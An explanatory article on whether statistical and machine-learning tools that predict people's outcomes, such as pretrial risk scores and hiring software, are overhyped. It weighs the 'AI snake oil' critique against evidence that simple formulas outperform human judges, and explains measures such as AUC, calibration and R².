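# Are AI tools that predict people's futures overhyped? The snake-oil critique and its evidence

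## What predictive tools do and how their accuracy is measured

A predictive tool is software that estimates a person's future outcome to inform a decision about them. Courts use these tools to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial, employers to estimate whether an applicant will do a job well, universities to find students who may drop out, and child welfare agencies to choose which families to investigate. Many of the tools are built with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of a programmer writing them.

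In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predictive AI often does not work at all. The book's title gave the snake-oil critique its name. Defenders reply that statistical prediction, though weak, often does better than the people who would otherwise decide. The two sides disagree partly about measurement, because the same tool can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

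### From past records to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool American courts consult when deciding how to release an arrested person before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 past cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study of its performance in New Mexico (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). The developers chose from hundreds of possible facts about each defendant and kept the nine that best predicted what happened next (Stanford Law School fact sheet, 2019). These cover age, the current charge and criminal history. The formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

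Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man on a felony charge, and court staff score him with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows them to use only administrative data, not anything he tells them in an interview. They put his age in one of three bands (20 or younger, 21 or 22, 23 or older) and his number of violent convictions in one of another three (none, one or two, three or more). Each answer earns points, with more points for facts that were more strongly linked to the outcome in past cases. According to *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, seven of the nine factors go into a total for new arrests, which the tool converts to a score from 1 to 6. Separate totals cover missed court hearings and arrests for violence.

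The score predicts whether someone will be arrested, but a judge cares whether they will commit a crime. The recorded outcome that a model predicts is its target, which stands in for the construct, the thing the decision-maker cares about. The two differ whenever someone commits a crime and isn't arrested, or police arrest someone who did nothing. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, add that arrests are probably a biased stand-in, because police watch Black people more closely. A model could therefore predict arrests very well and offending much less well. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine-learned predictions about individuals' futures to make decisions about them, and they find a similar gap between target and construct in every field they examined.

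| Tool | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| HireVue (hiring) | Job performance | Success after joining, such as sales, staying a year or client ratings | Hire or interview |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Investigate the family |
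| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical risk | Cost of care | Place in a programme for high-risk patients |

Local policy governs the last step from score to decision. Officials draw up a grid, called the release conditions matrix, that matches scores to conditions such as monthly check-ins and sets the thresholds at which treatment changes. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* states that the matrix applies only after a judge has decided to release someone, so it leaves detention out. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* also warns that scores should not on their own justify holding a person. Yet a matrix from the City of New Orleans sends defendants at the top risk level to a detention hearing. The same record can therefore lead to a monitoring plan in one city and a detention hearing in another, even when the prediction is the same.

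### How prediction differs from other uses of AI

In *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, Narayanan (2023) told a group of United States senators that most of these predictive tools are "simple regression models using century-old principles". A regression is a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The PSA's points are a rounded version that a clerk could work out on paper. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the term "AI" covers both these tools and ChatGPT, which have little in common in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. Buyers who have watched generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) improve may then assume that loan scoring has improved too.

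Prediction also differs from perception tasks such as transcribing speech, where the words are already in the recording and a listener can check the transcript. Translation has no single correct output, but competent translators broadly agree on what a good one looks like. Whether the 22-year-old man will be arrested next month is not yet a fact, and much of what will determine it is missing from his file. *A sneak peek into the book*, an earlier essay from the AI Snake Oil project, sorts AI tasks largely by this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the missing information with three defendants whose records are identical. One is remorseful, one is innocent and one intends to complete the crime, but all three receive the same score.

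Whether a tool is predictive depends on its task, whatever technique it uses. A language model that reads résumés to forecast job success is making a prediction, and Narayanan holds that the same limits apply to it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, likewise treat regressions and large language models alike when an institution uses them to predict. Some automated decisions involve no forecast. A program that applies written eligibility rules for a benefit is not a predictive tool, and neither is an essay grader that imitates human graders' marks.

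### Counting right and wrong flags

Severson and colleagues checked the PSA against what happened in 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. They had records of 53,268 cases but excluded most of them, mainly because jail data from other districts were unreliable. They also included only defendants whom courts had released, since people in jail have little chance to commit crimes outside it. They counted any new arrest or criminal charge before the case ended.

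| PSA score for new arrest | Defendants | Share with a new arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,310 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2,825 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 2,158 | 20.3% |
| 4 | 1,940 | 28.1% |
| 5 | 867 | 34.0% |
| 6 | 772 | 40.4% |

Across all of them, about 20% had a new arrest or charge. This is the base rate, the share of people in a group who have the outcome. It varies by place, and APPR reports 29.3% for new arrests in Pierce County, Washington. Every other measure has to be interpreted in light of the base rate.

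In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 500 will have some outcome, a base rate of 5%. A tool flags 60% of those 500 and wrongly flags 15% of the other 9,500.

| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,425 | 1,725 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,075 | 8,275 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, here 60%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 300 of 1,725, or 17%. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 people whom the tool classifies correctly. It correctly flags 300 people and correctly does not flag 8,075, so its accuracy is 84%.

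A tool that flags nobody would be 95% accurate, compared with 84% for the invented tool. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 32 performance measures, points out that the rarer the outcome, the more accurate it is to flag nobody. Some analysts instead use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 ignores the people a tool correctly leaves unflagged, so flagging nobody earns no credit. The invented tool's F1 is 0.27, but it rises to 0.91 if the analyst swaps the labels and measures how well the same predictions identify people who will *not* have the outcome. The review advises against using F1.

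The tool still has some value. People it flags have a 17% chance of the outcome, about 3.5 times the average, compared with 2.4% for those it doesn't flag. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what happens to the people flagged, because there are 4.75 wrong flags for each right one. If a flag brings an offer of tutoring or a call from a nurse, the programme is worthwhile as long as the benefit of one well-placed offer is more than 4.75 times the cost of a wasted one. If a flag means detention, the state locks up nearly five people who would not have offended for each one who would have, which few people would accept.

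Medical statisticians build this trade-off into the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, which implies that the benefit of operating on a cancer is nine times the harm of operating on a benign tumour. A measure called net benefit uses this ratio to weight wrong flags before subtracting them from right ones. If a wrong flag counts a ninth as much as a right one, the invented tool has a net benefit equivalent to 142 right flags per 10,000 people. If they count equally, its net benefit is minus 1,125, and flagging nobody would be better.

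Lowering the threshold misses fewer cases but produces more false alarms. Based on the New Mexico counts, a court that flagged everyone with a PSA score of 5 or 6 would flag 1,639 people, with a precision of 37% and a recall of 29%. Also flagging people with a score of 4 would raise recall to 54% but lower precision to 32%, and the court would then flag 3,579 people, a third of all defendants. Flagging only scores of 5 and 6 gives an accuracy of 77%, slightly below the accuracy of about 80% from flagging nobody.

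### Ranking people and getting the level right

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures accuracy without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Severson and colleagues found that the PSA had an AUC of 0.678 for new arrests in New Mexico and 0.584 for violence, for which it gives only a yes-or-no flag.

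People disagree about what to call such values. The New Mexico study calls the range from 0.64 to 0.70 "fair", while a 2023 validation report from Sonoma County, California, calls it "good", though both take their labels from the same 2013 publication. The invented tool, with its single flag, has an AUC of 0.725, which is "excellent" on Sonoma County's scale even though five of every six flags are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC as a clear measure of ranking, but say that no AUC value shows a model is useful, because AUC ignores the consequences of mistakes.

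AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions either, though even critics of these tools have presented it that way. In his statement to the senators, Narayanan put the accuracy of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis at "only 63%", identifying the figure as an AUC in a footnote. He then compared the tool to a coin flip, which is fair as a remark about ranking. But the figure does not mean that 37% of the tool's alerts or classifications were wrong.

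A model can also rank people well but get the level of risk badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues note that if someone divided all of ADNEX's estimates by 100, its AUC would stay the same, but even women at extreme risk would fall below the threshold for surgery. The agreement between predicted and observed risk is called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it scores at 20% should have the outcome. In a later group of 894 patients, ADNEX ranked very well, with an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

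Calibration gets worse when a tool is used in a place with a different base rate. According to APPR, people with the lowest PSA scores succeeded about 90% of the time in the places where the tool was developed and tested, but a court adopting it cannot know its own figure until it has collected data. Wang and colleagues report that the base rate of violent reoffending in some jurisdictions was less than a tenth of that in the PSA's training data, and that thresholds carried over from elsewhere led courts to detain too many people.

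### What a low R² means for a yes/no outcome

Researchers often measure how well life outcomes can be predicted using R², the share of variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means they are perfect. R² is fairly simple to interpret for quantities such as income or school grades, but a low value is easy to misread when the outcome either happens or doesn't, as with an arrest.

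Suppose that a share p of people will have the outcome. Giving everyone the same predicted risk, p, produces an average squared error of p(1−p), where the error is the gap between the prediction and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Now give each person a calibrated individual risk, r. The average squared error among people with risk r is r(1−r). Averaged over everyone, this comes to p(1−p) minus the variance of r, so the predictions remove an amount of error equal to their own variance. As a share of the original error, that is:

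R² = variance of predicted risk ÷ p(1−p)

*A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses the same ratio for disease risk. The denominator is the largest possible variance, which a model reaches only by giving everyone a risk of 0 or 1 and always being right, so an R² near 1 requires near-certainty about individuals.

If 10% of people have the outcome and R² is 0.05, the variance of predicted risk is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0045, which gives a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above average has a predicted risk of about 17%, compared with 10% on average. R² also equals the difference in average predicted risk between people who go on to have the outcome and people who do not. In this example those averages are 14.5% and 9.5%, so the two groups' predicted risks overlap heavily.

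The PSA shows the same thing in real data. Treating the arrest rate at each score as the predicted risk, the New Mexico figures give an R² of about 0.07. Yet defendants with a score of 6 had a new arrest or charge five times as often as those with a score of 1. About 60% of the people with the highest score still had no new arrest or charge. Either the R² or the fivefold difference could mislead on its own. A court can use such a difference to decide which defendants to send more reminders, but it is a poor basis for predicting what any one defendant will do.

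### Three questions in "does it work?"

All these measures show only how accurately a tool predicts its target, not whether it is better than the alternative. Without the PSA, a judge would still have to decide, using experience and the case file. Elsewhere the alternative may be a rule written by officials, such as a priority list for housing. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model. A tool with an AUC of 0.678 might be clearly better than that counterfactual or no better at all.

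Good accuracy statistics also don't show whether using the tool helps anyone. Liu and colleagues observe that systems sometimes fail to improve people's outcomes even when the model behind them predicts well. Outcomes depend largely on the action that follows the score. Higher PSA scores typically lead to closer monitoring, but APPR reports in its own review of the research that only one study found that monitoring reduced arrests, and only after 180 days or more. If so, a court could rank defendants perfectly by their risk of arrest and still prevent few arrests by monitoring the riskiest more closely. Court date reminders were more effective in the same review, raising appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent, and under APPR's model schemes every released defendant gets them, whatever their score.

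## The case that many of these tools cannot work as sold

In a 2019 talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan argued that much of what companies were selling as AI "does not and cannot work". His first example was software sold as a way to judge job applicants from a 30-second video, using their body language and speech patterns instead of what they say. He called it "an elaborate random number generator". Kapoor later told NDTV that in 2019 an employee of a company selling such assessments had called Narayanan in confidence and said the product was snake oil and probably could never work.

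Narayanan sorted AI tasks into three groups, a scheme he described as "crude but useful".

| Task | Examples | Verdict in 2019 | What limits accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising faces, transcribing speech, diagnosing disease from scans | "Genuine, rapid progress" | Very little, because each case has a right answer and more data helps |
| Automating judgement | Detecting spam or hate speech, grading essays | "Far from perfect, but improving" | Reasonable people disagree about the right answer |
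| Predicting social outcomes | Forecasting reoffending, job performance, terrorist risk or which children are at risk | "Fundamentally dubious" | Nobody can see the future |

He cited two results to support the last verdict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, the best models had 13,000 facts about each family and barely beat a regression that used four. A formula with only a defendant's age and number of prior offences did as well as COMPAS, a commercial court tool with 137 inputs.

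Narayanan's key claim, which he drew from these results, was that AI is "not substantially better" at forecasting how people's lives will go than a score someone could add up by hand from a few facts. He called the claim falsifiable and said he would change his mind or add caveats if contrary evidence appeared. His example of such a score was the points system for driving licences, which in effect forecasts who will have an accident. A complex model needs more personal data, moves power from experts to technology companies, and produces results nobody can explain, and these drawbacks are hard to justify if it is no more accurate than a simple score. Narayanan asked his audience to imagine a licence system in which a police officer enters a driver's details into a computer at every stop, until one day the computer bans the driver without giving a reason.

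The key claim is narrower than the talk's conclusion that AI "can't predict social outcomes". Licence points are also a prediction, and Narayanan noted that some studies had found them fairly well calibrated. In a written note he left out of the talk, he added, as defenders of statistical prediction do, that simple formulas often predict better than trained experts, whose judgements vary from day to day.

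### The book, and why buyers still buy

The slides spread widely online and led to the 2024 book, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". They write that most of it is predictive AI, which "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior". They do not expect forecasts of individual lives to improve steadily, as weather forecasts have.

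*Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a post in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes a more cautious case. It defines snake oil as applications that "do not (and perhaps cannot) work", but accepts that predictive AI can find broad statistical patterns and objects that companies market it as much more than that. On this reading, whether a product is snake oil depends partly on how it is sold. A vendor could honestly offer a tool with an AUC of 0.68 as a rough way to rank people, but the same tool could be snake oil if the vendor says it can tell which of them will fail.

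Some of the book's examples involve wrong predictions. An insurer in Medicare, the American health programme for people over 65, used an algorithm that estimated an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. After 17 days she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying. Other examples involve harmful uses of predictions that may be accurate. Maryland refused a 2013 proposal by the insurer Allstate for a pricing model that would have sharply raised rates for some customers, a disproportionate number of them over 62. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the model may have detected older people's reluctance to shop around. If so, it predicted well, and the objection is to how Allstate wanted to use the predictions.

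If so many of these tools do not work, the critique has to explain why they sell. Narayanan told an interviewer that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". A company that receives a thousand applications for one job has no good way to read them all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that software that cuts the list to ten meets the personnel department's need, even if it chooses the ten more or less at random. Narayanan has since suggested that employers may not care whether the software works. Ordinary interviews are also poor at identifying good workers, so an employer may lose little by switching to software, while saving money and gaining a legal defence. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why a court or a hospital would buy such a tool.

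Buyers also have trouble checking whether these tools work. AI as Normal Technology's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* (2022) describes a tool that Toronto used to predict when the water at public beaches would be safe. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy. The beaches stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe, and the tool did worse than the daily water tests the city had used before. Officials had not checked its performance during the summer. When questioned, they said a human always made the final decision, but did not say how often anyone had overruled the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a bait and switch when vendors promise to replace staff, then point to the staff when something goes wrong. Predictions about people can be harder to check. A city can learn within a day or two whether the water was safe, but an employer may wait a year to learn whether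 a new employee is any good, and never finds out about the applicants it rejected.

### Seven flaws of predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* is the most systematic version of the critique. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 news reports, papers, web pages and contest descriptions, including the top 100 New York Times search results for "algorithm", and found 47 possible cases of predictive optimization. They chose eight tools that had serious consequences, were widely used, were still in operation and were documented well enough to study. The eight predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of university, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. Developers commonly promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues identified seven flaws that undermine those promises and, they argue, cannot easily be fixed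 by engineering.

**Predictions and decisions.** An accurate forecast may not tell anyone what to do. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Decisions about people usually require more than a forecast. A university may correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because she is failing her courses and the other because he is moving to another city, but tutoring can help only her. The decision may also change the predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

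A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum, selects patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment will cost. People with poor access to health care cost less than equally sick people with good access, so the model underestimates how much care they need, and predicting cost more accurately would not fix this. Similarly, a company that selects salespeople by predicted sales may hire people who sell well but treat customers and colleagues badly.

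Developers often train a model on data about different people from those it will score. The lender Upstart has repayment data only for people who received loans, and HireVue builds its hiring models from data on people whom companies have already hired. Earlier decisions can also distort the data. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma because doctors had been more likely to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that treated these patients as low-risk could take away the care that had lowered their risk.

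**Limits to prediction.** Some causes of an outcome are missing from the records, and some crimes happen on the spur of the moment. Better software cannot supply the missing information. Wang and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis tool, which did much worse in an outside test than its developer had claimed. They also cite the credit scoring company FICO, which found that complex models were only slightly better than simple regressions and kept the regressions because they were easier to interpret. Their HireVue example is less clear. A study of the company's models reported AUCs from 0.68 to 0.81, depending on the industry. Wang and colleagues object that the study treated anything above 0.60 as fairly good without saying why. But 0.81 is well above the PSA's 0.678 and would count against the critics if independent researchers confirmed it.

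When two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score that makes mistakes cannot have both the same rate of wrong flags and the same rate of missed cases in each group. An invented example shows why. A tool gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and flags everyone at 60%.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at 60% and flagged | 500 | 100 |
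| Scored at 20% and not flagged | 500 | 900 |
| Will have the outcome | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those without the outcome | 200 of 600 (33%) | 40 of 760 (5%) |
| Missed, among those with the outcome | 100 of 400 (25%) | 180 of 240 (75%) |

A score of 60% means the same thing in both groups, yet an innocent member of group A is six times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. A developer and a critic can therefore disagree about whether the tool is fair, depending on whether they judge it by its calibration or by how often it flags innocent people. Wang and colleagues conclude that fairness is a political question that no adjustment to the model can settle. They add that few developers say which definition of fairness they use.

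People need a way to appeal mistakes, which means seeing their data, getting an explanation and reaching someone with the authority to change the result. This takes staff time. Velogica, a tool that rates life insurance applicants, is marketed as leaving fewer than 5% of applications to human underwriters, and a proper appeals process would reduce the staff time it saves. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool miscalculated some families' risk scores because of a technical fault, and the families had no way to find out. In the Dutch benefits scandal, parents wrongly accused of fraud could not correct the data behind the accusations.

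Once a score matters to people, they change their behaviour to game it. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most people can guess which answer is safer. Job applicants fill their résumés with words from the job advertisement. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, who tend to be younger. People with kidney disease would therefore have had less reason to protect their kidneys, because early failure would improve their chances of a transplant. This was one reason the proposal failed.

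Wang and colleagues conclude that all seven flaws apply to all eight tools, which makes 56 combinations. They found concrete evidence for 22 of these and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied most, account for 12 of the 22, while Velogica accounts for none. Partial evidence can be research on a similar tool or an argument by Wang and colleagues. They attribute the gaps to company secrecy and a lack of research. That is plausible, but a secretive company's tool could be better or worse than the tools researchers have examined.

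The selection of tools also matters, because a news search for "algorithm" is likely to turn up tools that have already caused controversy. AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* nevertheless calls the entire category "likely similarly flawed". Eight well-known cases justify checking a new tool for the same problems, but they cannot show how often new tools will have them. Several of the flaws also affect human decisions. An interviewer cannot observe future job performance either, and applicants rehearse for interviews.

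"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that such tools are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them first. It allows exceptions where mistakes do little harm, such as when a travel agency predicts who will want a holiday and advertises to them. It would hold governments to a higher standard than companies, and tools that impose burdens, such as detention, to a higher standard than tools that hand out opportunities.

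Wang and colleagues also propose alternatives. A university could set a minimum standard and choose by lottery among the applicants who meet it, openly acknowledging that nobody can tell which of them will do best. Officials could allocate scarce goods by broad categories that the public understands. The United States did this with early COVID-19 vaccines, giving priority to older people because age strongly predicted the risk of death, and to health workers partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. A model that ranked everyone by risk of death would not have taken that second reason into account. Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery would be unsuitable for setting bail, and that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

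### The assumption that the products work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar complaint about other critics of AI. It argues that scholars and policymakers had spent years debating whether AI was fair, explainable or trustworthy while taking for granted that it worked. For example, research on how much accuracy to give up for fairness assumes that the model was accurate in the first place. People who warn about the power of AI can make the same mistake. Many feared that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters by predicting their personalities, but its scores turned out to be "barely better than chance".

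Audits of hiring software mostly check the four-fifths rule, which says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Software that scored applicants at random would usually pass, because it would select about the same share of every group. An audit can therefore rule out one kind of discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the software can identify a good employee.

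To show that the assumption is often wrong, Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, drawn from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They sorted the causes into four types: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading claims. Only impossible tasks support the view that a tool *cannot* work. Some, such as detecting criminality from a face, are impossible in principle because there is no plausible link between the data and what is being predicted. Raji and colleagues consider the task of many predictive policing tools impossible in practice, because complete and accurate records of where crimes occur have never existed.

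Engineering failures are different because a competent team could have avoided them. In 2011, Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and they used the rest. Officials who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results. Better data and a working appeals process might have produced an acceptable system.

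The 283 cases show that AI products fail in many ways and that the failures can ruin people's lives. Raji and colleagues selected the cases because something had gone wrong, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common failure is.

### Three claims of different strength

The critics' arguments contain three separate claims, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the others.

The most modest claim is that **vendors have not shown that their products work**. It concerns particular products, and a vendor could refute it by letting independent researchers compare its product's scores with later outcomes for people who were not in the training data. For a hiring tool, researchers would score applicants, follow the ones who got jobs and publish the results whatever they are. Ideally the employer would also hire some low scorers to learn how they perform. Until a vendor does this,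 a buyer cannot tell whether the product is useful or worthless. Missing evidence is a good reason not to rely on a tool, but it does not prove that the tool fails.

Narayanan's key claim in 2019 was a stronger one, that **complex models add little to simple rules**. Researchers can test it by comparing a complex model with a simple benchmark, meaning a rule or regression with one or a few inputs, on the same task and the same new people. One clear win for the complex model would be an exception, but clear wins in several fields would refute the claim. Narayanan did not say how large an improvement would count as substantial. An increase in R² from 0.07 to 0.10 would make little difference to a judge deciding about one defendant, but it could be worth a lot to a lender with a million customers.

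Prediction could be useful even if complex models do no better than simple scores. The PSA is a simple points score, much closer to licence points than to the systems Narayanan criticises, and it separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in New Mexico. If complex models do no better, a court has no reason to pay for one, but it may still have a reason to use the PSA.

The boldest claim is that nobody can predict these outcomes well, whatever method they use. The book's statement that predictive AI will probably never work depends on this claim. A single model, formula or expert that predicted an outcome such as re-arrest with high accuracy among new people would disprove it. Proving it is harder, because there might always be better data. The best support would be repeated findings that accuracy stays about the same as researchers add more information, more people and better methods.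 If a model does badly because its records are thin, a developer could collect more, with some loss of privacy, but more records will not help if the outcome depends on a chance event next month.

Whether a tool works "well" also depends on the standard used. According to Murray's *How to spot real value in AI*, Narayanan said in a later MIT talk that criminal justice tools are less than 70% accurate at best, "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin". Accuracy is a poor standard, because a tool that flags nobody can be more than 70% accurate if the outcome it predicts occurs in fewer than 30% of cases. A better standard would be how many wrong flags a particular decision can justify.

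### Where the critics stand now

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI, Narayanan (2025) relies mainly on the modest claim. He writes that, as far as he knows, vendors of hiring tools have never allowed an independent audit of validity, which would check whether their scores measure or forecast what the vendors say they do. They have allowed bias audits and used the results to reassure customers. Narayanan argues that the attention to bias helped vendors avoid scrutiny of whether their products work.

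Narayanan suggests that the debate settled on fairness because it gave computer scientists clean mathematical problems, it gave lawyers new questions under existing law, and journalists found that readers immediately understood why discrimination was wrong. He also suggests that companies found it less threatening than demands to change how they make decisions. Narayanan was part of this movement and helped write a textbook on fairness in machine learning, an experience he describes as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He now calls fairness fixes "a bandage for a bandage" because the software covers up a broken hiring process and the audit covers up a problem with the software. He concedes that it is hard to test whether such fixes delay deeper reform or merely fail to bring it about.

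He thinks even an unbiased tool could do harm, because it demeans applicants to have to perform for a machine and work out which tricks will work. Employers mostly impose this on people applying for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. The objection would apply even to a tool that predicted job performance fairly well.

The essay is less critical of prediction than *Against Predictive Optimization*. Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole system around a model, including the officials who use it and the people it affects, and to weigh harms against benefits. He cites a study by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing serious crime, and they concluded that no existing tool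 can identify such people. Narayanan thinks that, for now, predictive tools should support human decision-makers instead of replacing them. He also cites a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues as an overview of methods for working out whom an intervention would help, instead of only predicting who is at risk. He and his three co-authors on *Against Predictive Optimization* are among that paper's many authors.

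Narayanan's snake-oil criticism largely does not extend to generative AI, which he called "very useful for every knowledge worker" in an interview that Fortune published in August (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*). He still objects to some of the hype around it. He remains sceptical of systems that make high-stakes predictions about people for employers, insurers, hospitals and courts, because the future is hard to predict and someone can lose a job, insurance cover or their freedom over a doubtful forecast.

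## The case that statistical prediction beats the alternative

A hospital with too few intensive care beds must decide who gets one, and an employer with hundreds of applicants must reject most of them. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a review of *AI Snake Oil*, the University of Toronto psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that such decisions always involve prediction, with or without software. A manager who hires on a hunch is still predicting who will do the job well. Inzlicht therefore wants to compare predictive tools with the people they would replace, whom he considers inconsistent, biased and very hard to improve.

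Inzlicht thinks several of the book's complaints apply equally to people. Job applicants can game video-interview software by arranging books behind them, but a friend of his with perfect eyesight once wore fake glasses to an interview to look smarter and older. Slow decisions also do harm. More than 260,000 people sought asylum in Canada in 2023, and the government takes about four years to decide a claim. He believes software could process claims faster and more accurately, but he cites no test of its accuracy on asylum cases. His broader claim, that predictive AI is usually better than current practice, relies on research that began long before machine learning.

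### Seventy years of comparisons

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions based on expert judgement with those from a rule based on how often each outcome occurred in past cases. He considered questions with only a few possible outcomes, where the expert and the rule used the same facts about a person. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht writes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that Meehl concluded the rule would never do worse than the expert. Meehl still thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

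In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about men who appeared before the Illinois Parole Board, such as their age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the results. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess compared his rule, with a cutoff of ten favourable facts, with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When they thought a man unlikely to violate parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for the rule. When they thought a violation likely, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%, the same as the rule. The rule was about as good as the better psychiatrist on each measure. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the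 psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

The best-known meta-analysis of such studies, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 comparisons. Recht reports that rules were clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and experts were clearly more accurate in less than 6%. He counts a difference as clear if it is at least about five percentage points. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured statistics, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favoured experts.

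Experts rarely did better than algorithms, but about half the time they did no worse. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) argue in *Noise* that ties should count as wins for algorithms because algorithms cost less. That is reasonable for a formula a clerk can work out on paper, but a commercial product with licence fees, data collection and an appeals process may not be cheaper than the staff it replaces.

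### Why crude formulas do so well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even badly designed formulas could predict better than experts. A normal regression chooses weights to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes also tried choosing the weights at random, and putting all the facts on a common scale and weighting them equally. In both cases he first made sure that each fact counted in the right direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised predicted grades.

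The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The "model of the judge" is a regression that imitates a judge's ratings.

| Outcome and judges | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
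| First-year grades, 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

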